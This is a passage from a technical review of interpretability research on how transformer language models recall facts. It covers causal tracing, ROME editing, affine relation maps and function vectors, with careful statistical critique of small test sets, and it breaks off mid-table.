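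#### Known under which prompt?

Whether a pair counts as known also depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues collected facts that the model answered correctly under one wording and missed under another. Given "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model produced "mathematics". When the prompt was a question about his professional field, the model's response was that this was not clear from the biographical information provided. A filter based on the question would have removed a fact that the model had stored.

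The choice of demonstrations can have the same effect. For athletes' positions, GPT-J got an average of 243 pairs right, with a standard deviation of 94 between trials. The wording was the same each time, so the differences must come from which eight athletes were used as demonstrations and which were left to test. The demonstrations are the more likely cause, because more than 900 athletes were left to test in every trial.

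Research teams also set different thresholds for counting a fact as "known", so a fact can qualify in one study but not in another, even with the same model. Hernandez and colleagues required the correct object to be the model's top prediction. Chughtai and colleagues accepted it among the ten highest-scoring tokens, although it usually came first. Jiang and colleagues had the model generate ten tokens and looked for the answer among them, after excluding outputs with negations or several options.

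The rejected pairs can also be informative. Jiang and colleagues converted the hidden states at intermediate layers directly into token scores to see whether the correct answer appeared before a wrong output. The correct answer ranked first in about 31% of the failed cases, compared with 78% of the successful ones. In some failures, the model seems to have produced the correct answer at an intermediate layer and replaced it in later layers, which an experiment restricted to correct outputs would miss.

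#### Does filtering change the result?

Todd and colleagues are among the few who report results with and without the filter. They added function vectors to GPT-J's hidden states in prompts without demonstrations and measured how often the model then performed the task. In the filtered version, they kept only the queries that GPT-J had answered correctly after ten demonstrations. Accuracy was very similar in both versions, though slightly lower without the filter on a few tasks.

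This is reassuring for those tasks, but simple arithmetic limits how far the two figures could have differed. Suppose that a share f of the pairs passes the filter, and that the accuracy after the intervention is A on these pairs and B on the rest. Then

filtered − unfiltered = A − [fA + (1 − f)B] = (1 − f)(A − B)

This difference can't exceed 1 − f. If a model passes on 90% of the pairs, the filter can change the result by at most ten percentage points, however badly the intervention works on the rest. GPT-J passes on about 18% of the mother pairs, so the limit there is over 80 points. Todd and colleagues also excluded tasks on which GPT-J did poorly even with demonstrations, so their comparison doesn't show whether filtering is harmless when the model fails on most pairs.

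### What is a score on 16 capitals worth?

Hernandez and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.84 for the prompt "The capital of [subject] is". Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. It differs from the model's accuracy on capitals, which is 100% after filtering.

If the 16 test countries were a random sample, and the map had the same independent chance of success on each, the binomial standard error of the score would be

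√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.84 × 0.16/16) ≈ 0.09

This is the typical distance between the score on one sample of 16 countries and the score on a very large number of countries. A 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 0.60 to 0.95, so the map might work for anywhere from three in five countries to nearly all of them. The team's four templates for capitals averaged between 0.84 and 0.87, a difference of about half a country out of 16.

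The 0.84 is an average over 24 trials, each with newly drawn demonstrations. It is tempting to count 24 × 16 = 384 test results and calculate a standard error of 0.02. But there are still only 24 countries, and each one serves as a test item in about 16 of the trials. Suppose that the map always succeeds on France and always fails on Peru. Testing Peru 16 times then produces the same failure 16 times, which tells us nothing about Bolivia or Ghana. With many trials, the average approaches the map's success rate on the 24 listed countries, and the standard error for countries in general is

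√(0.84 × 0.16/24) ≈ 0.07

Redrawing is still worthwhile because it averages out the effect of which eight countries happen to serve as demonstrations, though it can't average out the choice of the 24 countries on the list.

The published score is 0.84 ± 0.09, where 0.09 is the standard deviation between trials. This measures how much the score changes when the experimenter divides the same 24 countries differently, so it doesn't necessarily cover the same uncertainty as the binomial figure, even though the two match. If the model always succeeded or always failed on a given country, as in the example of France and Peru, drawing 16 of the 24 would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The larger observed value suggests that the model gets some countries right with one set of demonstrations and wrong with another.

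Only adding more countries would reduce the remaining uncertainty. On the 197 capitals that Todd and colleagues collected, a score of 0.84 would have a standard error of about 0.03. That list covers nearly every country in the world, so errors in the pairs may matter more than sampling error.

### Averaging over pairs or relations

In the LRE suite, 87% of the pairs are factual, but only 26 of the 47 relations are. Averaging over pairs estimates how well the map works for a random pair from the suite, while averaging over relations estimates this for a random relation.

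For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.59 over relations. Weighting their published scores by the number of test pairs lowers the average to about 0.49. Most of the difference comes from the non-factual relations, which cover words, everyday knowledge and stereotypes. They make up 43% of the relations but only 15% of the test pairs, and the map works better on them, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.48 on the factual relations. Separate averages for the groups are more useful here than either overall figure.

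Neither mean estimates how the method would do on relations in general, because the 47 relations are not a random sample from a larger collection. For instance, the suite counts a country's capital and its largest city as two relations, although many countries have the same answer for both. Results from Todd and colleagues give a sense of how much the selection can matter. With function vectors added, GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations was 57.5% on the six tasks they chose for their main results and described as a representative sample, and 46.1% on 34 others.

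Another summary is the number of relations above some threshold. Hernandez and colleagues write that faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. Short lists make such counts unstable. Singers and their bands score 0.64 on 13 test pairs, while countries and their currencies score 0.58 on about 19. The standard errors are about 0.13 and 0.11, so a different selection of test pairs could easily have put the first relation below 60% and the second above it.

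### Choosing settings separately for each relation

Hernandez and colleagues also had to choose the layer from which the map takes the subject's hidden state. In a further test, they ran the map in reverse to work out how to change the state for France so that the model would output, say, Rome. Inverting the full map amplifies noise, so they kept only its strongest directions and had to choose how many. For each relation, they tried many combinations of layer and number of directions and kept the one with which this editing test succeeded most often. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of pairs for making the choice.

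The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose five layers are equally good, each with a true success rate of 0.84, and the experimenter tests each on a different set of 16 countries. The highest score would on average exceed the true rate by about 0.1. The real inflation is probably smaller, because every layer is tested on the same countries and the layers' errors partly coincide. But the search also covered more than five combinations, which pushes the inflation up.

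The chosen layers give some reason for caution, because the search picked layer 3 for capitals and layer 10 for largest cities, although the two relations should work in much the same way. Either the layer makes little difference over this range, or chance affected the choice. Chance is most likely to have inflated the editing score for capitals, 0.99, because the team chose the settings to maximise it. Faithfulness is less at risk, since they didn't tune for it directly. Chance also matters less for long lists. For the continents of landmarks, with nearly 800 test pairs, a lucky choice of layer could raise the score by only a point or two.

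A related choice affects the paper's general finding that relations with high faithfulness also have high editing scores. The correlation between the two is 0.84 in GPT-J. The maps underestimated how strongly the output responds to changes in the subject, so the team multiplied the maps for all relations by the same constant, which they chose to make the two measures agree best. The correlation was 0.58 without the constant, and 0.74 when they chose the layer and the number of directions for faithfulness instead of editing success. The two measures are clearly related, but 0.84 is close to the most favourable estimate.

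In their main comparison, Todd and colleagues added the function vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, instead of tuning the layer for each task. They chose this position because it worked well in practice, so the choice isn't fully independent of the results. Still, a single setting for about 40 tasks is far less able to overfit one short list of pairs than a setting tuned on that list.

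If the best layer differs between relations, the experimenter can choose it on one set of pairs and score it on another. For capitals, this would mean eight countries for demonstrations, eight for choosing the layer and eight for the final score, whose standard error would rise to 0.13. A better option for such a short list is to choose the layer that works best on the other relations and test it on all 16 remaining capitals. The score might be lower than with the best layer for capitals, but the experimenter would not have used any capitals to choose the layer.

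## How does a model recall a fact when the prompt names the relation?

The prompt "The capital of France is" names the relation, so a model can combine France with "capital" to produce Paris without having to infer the relation. To study where and how this happens, researchers use a relation-task suite's labels, which mark the subject words in each prompt. With these labels, a program can damage, replace or cut off the subject in a thousand prompts and treat the remaining words as the relation.

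### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For example, tracing how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
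2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and Seattle becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean hidden state, at one token position and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

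Two differences in the probability of the correct object summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged these across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and repeated the third run for every position and layer. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

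States at the final position in the last layers necessarily had a large effect too, because the model computes its output from them. The result at the subject was new. The last subject token plausibly matters most, because attention only carries information forwards, so this is the first position where the model has the whole name.

The team then restored one component at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored a clean state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Early states therefore seem to help mainly because later feed-forward layers process them. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

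From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the final position.

The tracing result alone doesn't establish where the facts are stored. A clean state after layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have computed, including the identity of the subject. If restoring that state makes the model predict Seattle again, the state is sufficient input for the remaining layers, but the link between the Space Needle and Seattle could be in the weights of earlier or later layers. The average may also mix real recall with lucky guesses, which could produce different tracing results.

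### Noise or another subject

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with a different corruption. They took 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data and replaced one subject with another that had the same number of tokens, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

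They found the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with a substitute subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

The gap may come partly from what each corruption removes. The Colosseum is also a famous landmark in a European capital, so swapping it in keeps that information and removes only the original landmark's identity. Noise can remove both the identity and the general information. Restoring a clean state then recovers more, and the extra recovery could come from layers that recognise a landmark rather than layers that recall its city.

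Zhang and Nanda suggest another explanation, that noise creates inputs unlike anything in training and disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On ordinary prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer direct 0.58 of their attention to Mary. With noise on the second "John", they direct 0.26 to Mary and 0.21 to John. Restoring the heads that normally steer attention towards Mary fully repaired the output after a swap of names, but only about half repaired it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, swapping even produced a sharper peak than noise did.

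The number of layers restored together also affects how localised recall appears to be. Restoring several layers together had a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone, and for windows of five layers it was 1.75 times as large. The single-layer peak was fairly weak.

The results also depend on how the effect is measured. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the correct answer after a swap, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.3 times that at the middle subject tokens. When they measured the difference between the logits of the correct and substitute answers, the ratio was only 1.2. When they used noise instead of a swap and again measured the logit difference, the ratio fell to 0.8, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. The evidence that the subject matters still holds under these changes, but the narrower claim that recall happens at the subject's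 last token, in a few middle layers, is much less secure.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. A key vector k represents the subject, and the layer adds Wk when it processes that subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed k by averaging the layer's activations at the last subject token over 50 short random introductions. They then searched for an output v that would make the model predict Paris without disturbing its general description of the subject. Finally, they changed the matrix to

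W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small.

After editing, the model produced the new object 99.8% of the time on 10,000 facts from a standard editing test. But ordinary training of one layer on the new fact achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer had stored the old fact. Separating the methods requires checking paraphrases and neighbouring facts, as CounterFact does.

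*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can change a fact in a model by editing weights outside the location that localisation methods identify. A successful edit at a layer therefore cannot confirm a tracing result. For example, if layer 10 adds "Seattle" to the state for the Space Needle, an edit at layer 20 could change the answer by adding a stronger signal for "Paris", even though layer 20 had no part in storing the original fact. The finding doesn't entirely contradict Meng and colleagues, who had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact.

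### How the object reaches the final position

This mismatch between tracing and editing motivated Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) to follow the information from the subject to the output in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

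They began with attention knockout, which stops the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions. It sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information could easily get around a block in one layer.

The final position in the prompt seems to receive the relation first and information from the subject later. Blocking information from the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

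Next, they examined what the subject's hidden state contains by the time attention reads it. They converted the state directly into token scores, as the model does with the output of its last layer. For the last token of "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, the highest-scoring tokens at layer 22 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football".

To measure this across many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words, and calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared among the remaining words. The share rose to almost 50% in the upper layers at the last subject token, well above other positions. It was 4% for GPT-2 XL and 12% for GPT-J in the averaged token embeddings, before any layer had processed the name.

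Deleting the updates from ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while deleting attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues use the term "subject enrichment" for the process in which early feed-forward layers add many facts about a subject to its state, whichever fact the prompt asks for. The measure is rough, since words like "retired" and "career" count as facts about Joe Montana. Converting states directly into tokens is also less reliable in early layers, though the team doubts that this explains the whole increase.

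The model still has to select one fact. At each layer, the team checked whether the update that attention added to the final position ranked the eventual answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for feed-forward updates. When the team blocked the final position from attending to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30%.

Immediately before attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent item there. When the team fed attention the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment was complete, it extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

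In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the team also found an attention head whose weights linked a subject token to the answer. So attention heads appear to store some facts, in addition to those in feed-forward layers.

In the France example, "capital" reaches the final position early. Meanwhile, the state for France accumulates attributes such as Paris, French and the euro, and a later attention head copies Paris to the final position. This account fits many of the prompts, but for nearly a third of all prompts, no attention update ranked the answer first.

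### An affine map from subject to object

Hernandez and colleagues asked what computation gets one object out of an enriched subject state. Let s be the hidden state at the last subject token after some middle layer, and o the last-layer state from which the model predicts the object. For a prompt with context c, the rest of the network computes

o = F(s, c)

F includes all the remaining layers and is not linear in general. The team hypothesized that, for a fixed relation, F behaves almost like an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant vector.

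Near one particular subject s₀, calculus guarantees such an approximation:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Js₀

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. For GPT-J, it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Any smooth function has a Jacobian, so its existence says nothing about relations. The hypothesis is that one map also works for subjects far from s₀. To test it, the team averaged J and b over the eight demonstration subjects to obtain W and b for the relation, which gives the map

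LRE(s) = βWs + b

The scaling factor β corrects the maps' underestimate of changes in the output. Between pairs of athletes, the true change in o was about 2.5 times the estimate, and between pairs of countries in the capitals task it was 4.2 times. The transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale hidden states, may partly cause this underestimate. For GPT-J, the team set β to 2.25.

The value of β strongly affects faithfulness, which is how often the map's answer matches the model's. Average faithfulness across relations was 0.59 with rescaling and 0.43 without it (β = 1). At β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, so its score of 0.17 is a useful baseline for judging the other values.

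#### Running the map backwards

A map could predict the model's answers without describing how the model gets them, which is why the team also used it in reverse to edit subjects. Miles Davis leads to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". If o and o′ are the corresponding output states, the map gives the change in the subject that should turn one answer into the other:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. They dropped β here, which makes the edit larger. They then added Δs to the state for Miles Davis and counted the edit as a success if the model predicted "guitar". The success rate, which they call causality, averaged 0.81 in GPT-J.

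For comparison, they used ordinary activation patching, replacing the state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. On the relations they plotted, the calculated edit did about as well as this replacement across layers. Writing the output state for "guitar" directly into the subject's position produced a different pattern, so the calculated edit was not just inserting the answer there.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. This makes sense because an edit only has to push the state in one useful direction, and the model's remaining layers can then compute the output, while a faithful map has to replace those layers.

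#### Evidence for enrichment

The maps also provide separate support for subject enrichment. Faithfulness was much lower when Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's embedding, before the first layer, so the middle layers must add information that the map depends on.

They also applied the maps to prompts that mislead the model. One kind states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, then asks for the capital. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true object first only 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time. The subject's state often still contained enough information to recover the true object, even when the model went on to output the false one.

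### Why do chief executives fail?

Hernandez and colleagues found good affine maps for 48% of the relations. One of the others links companies to their chief executives, and no linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on it at any layer. GPT-J could name many of these chief executives. The paper reports the number as 69 in its text and as an average of about 90 in its table.

The team noticed that the worst-scoring relations tend to have people or companies as objects. They tentatively suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it uses a more complicated procedure, perhaps spread over several layers. The number of different objects in the list can't be the whole reason, since the 24 countries have 24 different capitals and the map for capitals scored 0.84. The team's explanation could still hold, because the world has only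 about 200 capitals but far more people who could run a company.

Another possibility is that the model first moves the company's identity to the final position and looks up the chief executive's name there, rather than putting the name into the company's state in advance. Then F would include the lookup, and an affine map would have to reproduce a list of arbitrary pairings. These explanations are compatible, and the faithfulness scores can't distinguish between them.

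The ranking of relations by faithfulness is fairly stable across models. GPT-J's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's. So the difference between relations probably has something to do with the relations or their lists, rather than with one model's training. In newer models, Popovič and Färber found that the range of objects a relation allows helps predict how well a linear classifier can recognise the relation. This is only indirect evidence, because recognising that a sentence is about chief executives is a different task from producing the right name.

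### Separate relations or shared properties?

A map that works for capitals may represent something broader than "capital of". Christ and colleagues argue that the maps usually extract coarse properties such as "country" or "gender".

Their first evidence is that the maps share a lot of structure. Storing a separate matrix for each of the 47 relations in the LRE suite takes 788 million numbers for GPT-J. They replaced these matrices with one system that builds each relation's matrix from shared components and a vector for that relation. The system used fewer than a million numbers and was more accurate than matrices they had compressed separately.

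Christ and colleagues also tested each map on the other relations. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were largely interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map trained for characteristics. In an extended set of 79 relations, maps that yield countries also worked on one another's subjects, as did maps that yield antonyms. They found similar groups in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

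The evidence for separate relations comes from the original 47, where most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on others. The groups are clearest in the extended set, which the team built to contain overlapping relations. High scores across relations can also have trivial causes. Gender relations have two possible answers in this suite, so two maps can often agree just by favouring the same one. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

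Hernandez and colleagues derived their maps from the model's responses to small changes and compared the maps' outputs with the model's predictions, while Christ and colleagues trained theirs to output the true objects. Training can find a usable pattern in the hidden states even if the model doesn't use it, so Christ and colleagues' results are better evidence of what the states contain than of how the model uses them.

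Both readings may be partly right. One "country" map could serve for landmarks, cities and dishes, because each of these usually has one obvious country. Capital and currency need different maps, because one has to take France to Paris and the other has to take it to the euro. A stricter test would use subjects that have two different objects of the same kind, such as Marie Curie, who was born in Poland and became a French citizen. If the maps for birthplace and citizenship both returned Poland, they would be extracting "a country associated with this person". Existing suites contain few such cases.

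### Several contributions to one answer

According to Chughtai and colleagues, several weaker signals can add up to the right fact, so the model does not have to select it in one step. They studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, using direct logit attribution. This method estimates how much each attention head and feed-forward layer raises or lowers the score of any token, which is possible because the final hidden state is a sum of their updates. They also divided each head's contribution according to the tokens it came from.

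For each prompt, they compared the correct answer with two sets of wrong ones. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", one set has other facts about the Colosseum, such as Rome, and the other has other countries, such as Spain. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, even irrelevant ones. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
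- Relation heads attend to the relation words and promote many possible objects, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- Feed-forward layers also promote many objects that fit the relation.

A made-up example shows how the right answer can win even if no component favours it on its own:

| Token | Subject heads | Relation heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
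| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The subject heads promote Rome most, and the relation heads promote Italy and Spain equally. Italy has the highest total because it is the only token that both groups promote.

The team tested whether relation heads ignore the subject by patching the strongest ones with activations from other prompts. On average, performance did not fall. The boundaries between head types are set by convention. A head counts as a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation words do. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

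This account changes how one should read many patching experiments. If the experimenter swaps France for Italy and measures the difference between the scores of Paris and Rome, a head that promotes all capitals equally has no effect on the result. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure because it removes components that are not specific to the answer. Chughtai and colleagues object that it leaves out part of the explanation, since the model also has to work out that the answer is a capital. The better measure depends on whether the experimenter wants to explain why the model chose Paris over Rome or over every other word.

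#### Where France becomes Paris

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* places the lookup somewhere different than Geva and colleagues do. For capitals, it reports that attention heads carry the identity of France to the final position. Feed-forward layers there strengthen that signal, and a deep one then shifts it towards Paris, as if applying a function get_capital to France. The study also covers other relations, including products and their developers, and reports that the last layer tends to lower the correct answer's score.

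If the model converts France to Paris only at the final position, it is less necessary for the state for France to contain Paris beforehand. But the model could use both routes, which is roughly what the additive account would lead us to expect. How much it uses each route may also vary by relation.

None of these accounts explains how individual neurons store a fact. Nanda and colleagues studied this in *Fact Finding*, using athletes and their sports. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early feed-forward layers at the end of the athlete's name, after which a linear readout gave the sport, but they could not explain how the neurons in those layers turn the tokens of a name into the right sport. There may be no simpler description to find, because nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball and the model has to memorise each case.

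### Moving the relation instead of the subject

Most of these experiments change the subject and leave the relation alone. Variengien and Winsor did the reverse with request-patching, for which they built ORION. The method copies the hidden state at the final position from one prompt into another that differs in both subject and relation. With countries, the prompts could be "The capital of France is" and "The currency of Japan is". After the experimenter copies the final state from the France prompt into the Japan prompt at some layer, there are three informative outcomes:

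- "yen" means that the copied state had no effect on the answer.
- "Paris" means that the state already contained the answer.
- "Tokyo" means that the state contained the request for a capital, and that the model applied it to the new subject in later layers.

The last outcome requires the second subject to have an object for the first relation, so every subject in an ORION set has to fit every relation in that set.

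Variengien and Winsor tested 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, their results pointed to the "Tokyo" outcome at middle layers. In this outcome, the final position first represents the request, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. This agrees with the order that Geva and colleagues found with attention knockout. However, most ORION tasks supply the answer in the prompt, for example in a short story followed by a question, so the results are stronger evidence about how models find information in a text than about how they recall it from their weights.

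### Newer models

The basic experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek families. It tested each model on 100 CounterFact prompts that that model answered correctly.

When the team added noise to the subject, restoring early feed-forward outputs had a strong effect in GPT and LLaMA models, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect, which in some models exceeded the feed-forward effect. But the pattern was different when the team held components at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when they did this to the layers with the most concentrated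 effects.

| Model | Attention held | Feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, feed-forward layers are more important than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the models where it had seemed to matter most. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a single attention layer. They therefore deleted either all attention updates or all feed-forward updates at the last subject token across five consecutive layers, and measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Deleting attention updates in early layers now caused a substantial drop in that number in the Qwen models.

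They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but there is a simpler explanation for the drop. If "Montana" can't attend to "Joe", the model can't identify which Montana the prompt is about, so it will fail to recall facts about the quarterback wherever they are stored. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in this test too, and the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent. The safer conclusion is that feed-forward layers at the subject remain important in newer models and that the contribution of early attention varies.

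Popovič and Färber studied the relation rather than the subject, in three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a sentence expresses, using the model's activations just before it produces the object. With five training examples per relation, the classifiers were about 90% accurate when they received each attention head's contribution separately, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% when they received only the contributions from the last subject token.

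Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the final position from words outside the subject, as it did in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. This result shows only that the information is present, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. Hochman and colleagues (2026) describe factual retrieval as redundant and distributed. If they are right, that would help explain why restoring one state, deleting one component and editing one layer so often point to different places in the model.

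## How does a model infer the relation from examples?

When a model completes the unlabelled list "Japan: Tokyo, Italy: Rome, Kenya: Nairobi, France:", some internal signal at the final colon must make it produce a capital rather than a currency or another country. Researchers have tried to find this signal and copy it into the model as it processes a prompt without demonstrations, to see whether the model still performs the task.

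### The shuffled-label control

To measure what the solved pairs contribute, an experimenter needs a second prompt that looks the same but doesn't demonstrate the relation. Todd and colleagues kept the subjects and objects of the demonstrations but paired them at random. The list of capitals might become "Japan: Nairobi, Italy: Tokyo, Kenya: Rome, France:". Machine-learning researchers often call the objects labels, so this is called a shuffled-label prompt.

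Shuffling preserves the vocabulary, the layout and the length, so if the model does better on the original list, the pairing must be the reason. A random shuffle leaves one pair intact on average, however long the list is, unless the experimenter prevents this.

The shuffled list still gives a strong hint about the task, because every subject is a country and every object is a capital. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of the queries correctly after shuffled demonstrations, compared with 5.5% after no demonstrations. For Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%. These percentages cover only queries that the model had answered correctly after ten intact demonstrations. Part of the gain probably comes from the layout, because a country's name on its own does little to indicate that the answer should be a single word.

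How much information shuffling removes also depends on the relation. A shuffled list of countries and capitals still suggests capitals, but a shuffled list of people and countries could be about birthplace, citizenship or place of death, and only the correct pairing can show which.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which demonstrations can help. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and outputs in the prompt and relies on its training for the rest. The pairing then makes no difference to the prediction:

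P(answer | query, pairs) = P(answer | query, inputs, outputs)

In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

To separate the two, they used 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt had three versions. The first had the correct labels. The second had labels drawn at random from the possible ones, so that only task recognition could help. The third had arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels and no wording that described the task, so the model had to learn the mapping. They randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

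With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. But even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about ten percentage points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct labels.

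These results qualify a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that correct labels hardly matter for in-context learning. Pan and colleagues point out that most of those experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations. They found that small models performed only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones, but the gap widened in larger models with more demonstrations.

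Relation tasks don't fit neatly into either task learning or task recognition. Task learning in the strict sense can't supply a missing fact. If an experimenter gave every country an arbitrary number, demonstrations with other countries wouldn't reveal the number for France. To complete a list of capitals, the model must therefore recognise a relation it has already stored. But it may need the correct pairs to do so, as with birthplace and citizenship, whereas task recognition as defined above ignores the pairing. Pan and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which a model matches patterns in the demonstrations to concepts from its training, and suggest that this might count as an advanced form of task recognition. Their experiments cover only classification, so they don't show how common such matching is in relation tasks.

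### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues used the shuffled prompts to find the attention heads that carry information about the relation. They examined only attention heads, since nothing else can bring information from the demonstrations to the last token. For capitals, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query, and record the output of every head h at the last token. Average each head's outputs over the prompts to get ā(h). Because the countries vary from prompt to prompt, averaging largely cancels what is specific to any of them and keeps what the prompts have in common.
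2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt. Replace the output of one head with its average ā(h), leave the other heads alone, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer:

   gain(h) = P(right answer, with head h replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

3. Repeat this for every head, average the gains over many prompts and all tasks, and rank the heads.
4. Add up the average outputs of the highest-ranked heads:

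   v(capitals) = sum of ā(h) over the top heads

The sum v is the function vector. The team used the top ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. The ranking pools all the tasks, so the same ten heads supply the vectors for capitals and antonyms, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the objects of the demonstrations. Summing outputs from different layers is reasonable because every head adds to the same running hidden state.

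To test a function vector, the team added it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. They compared it with a simpler vector, the average hidden state at the last token of correct prompts. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Vector added | Shuffled prompt | Zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
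| GPT-J | Average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
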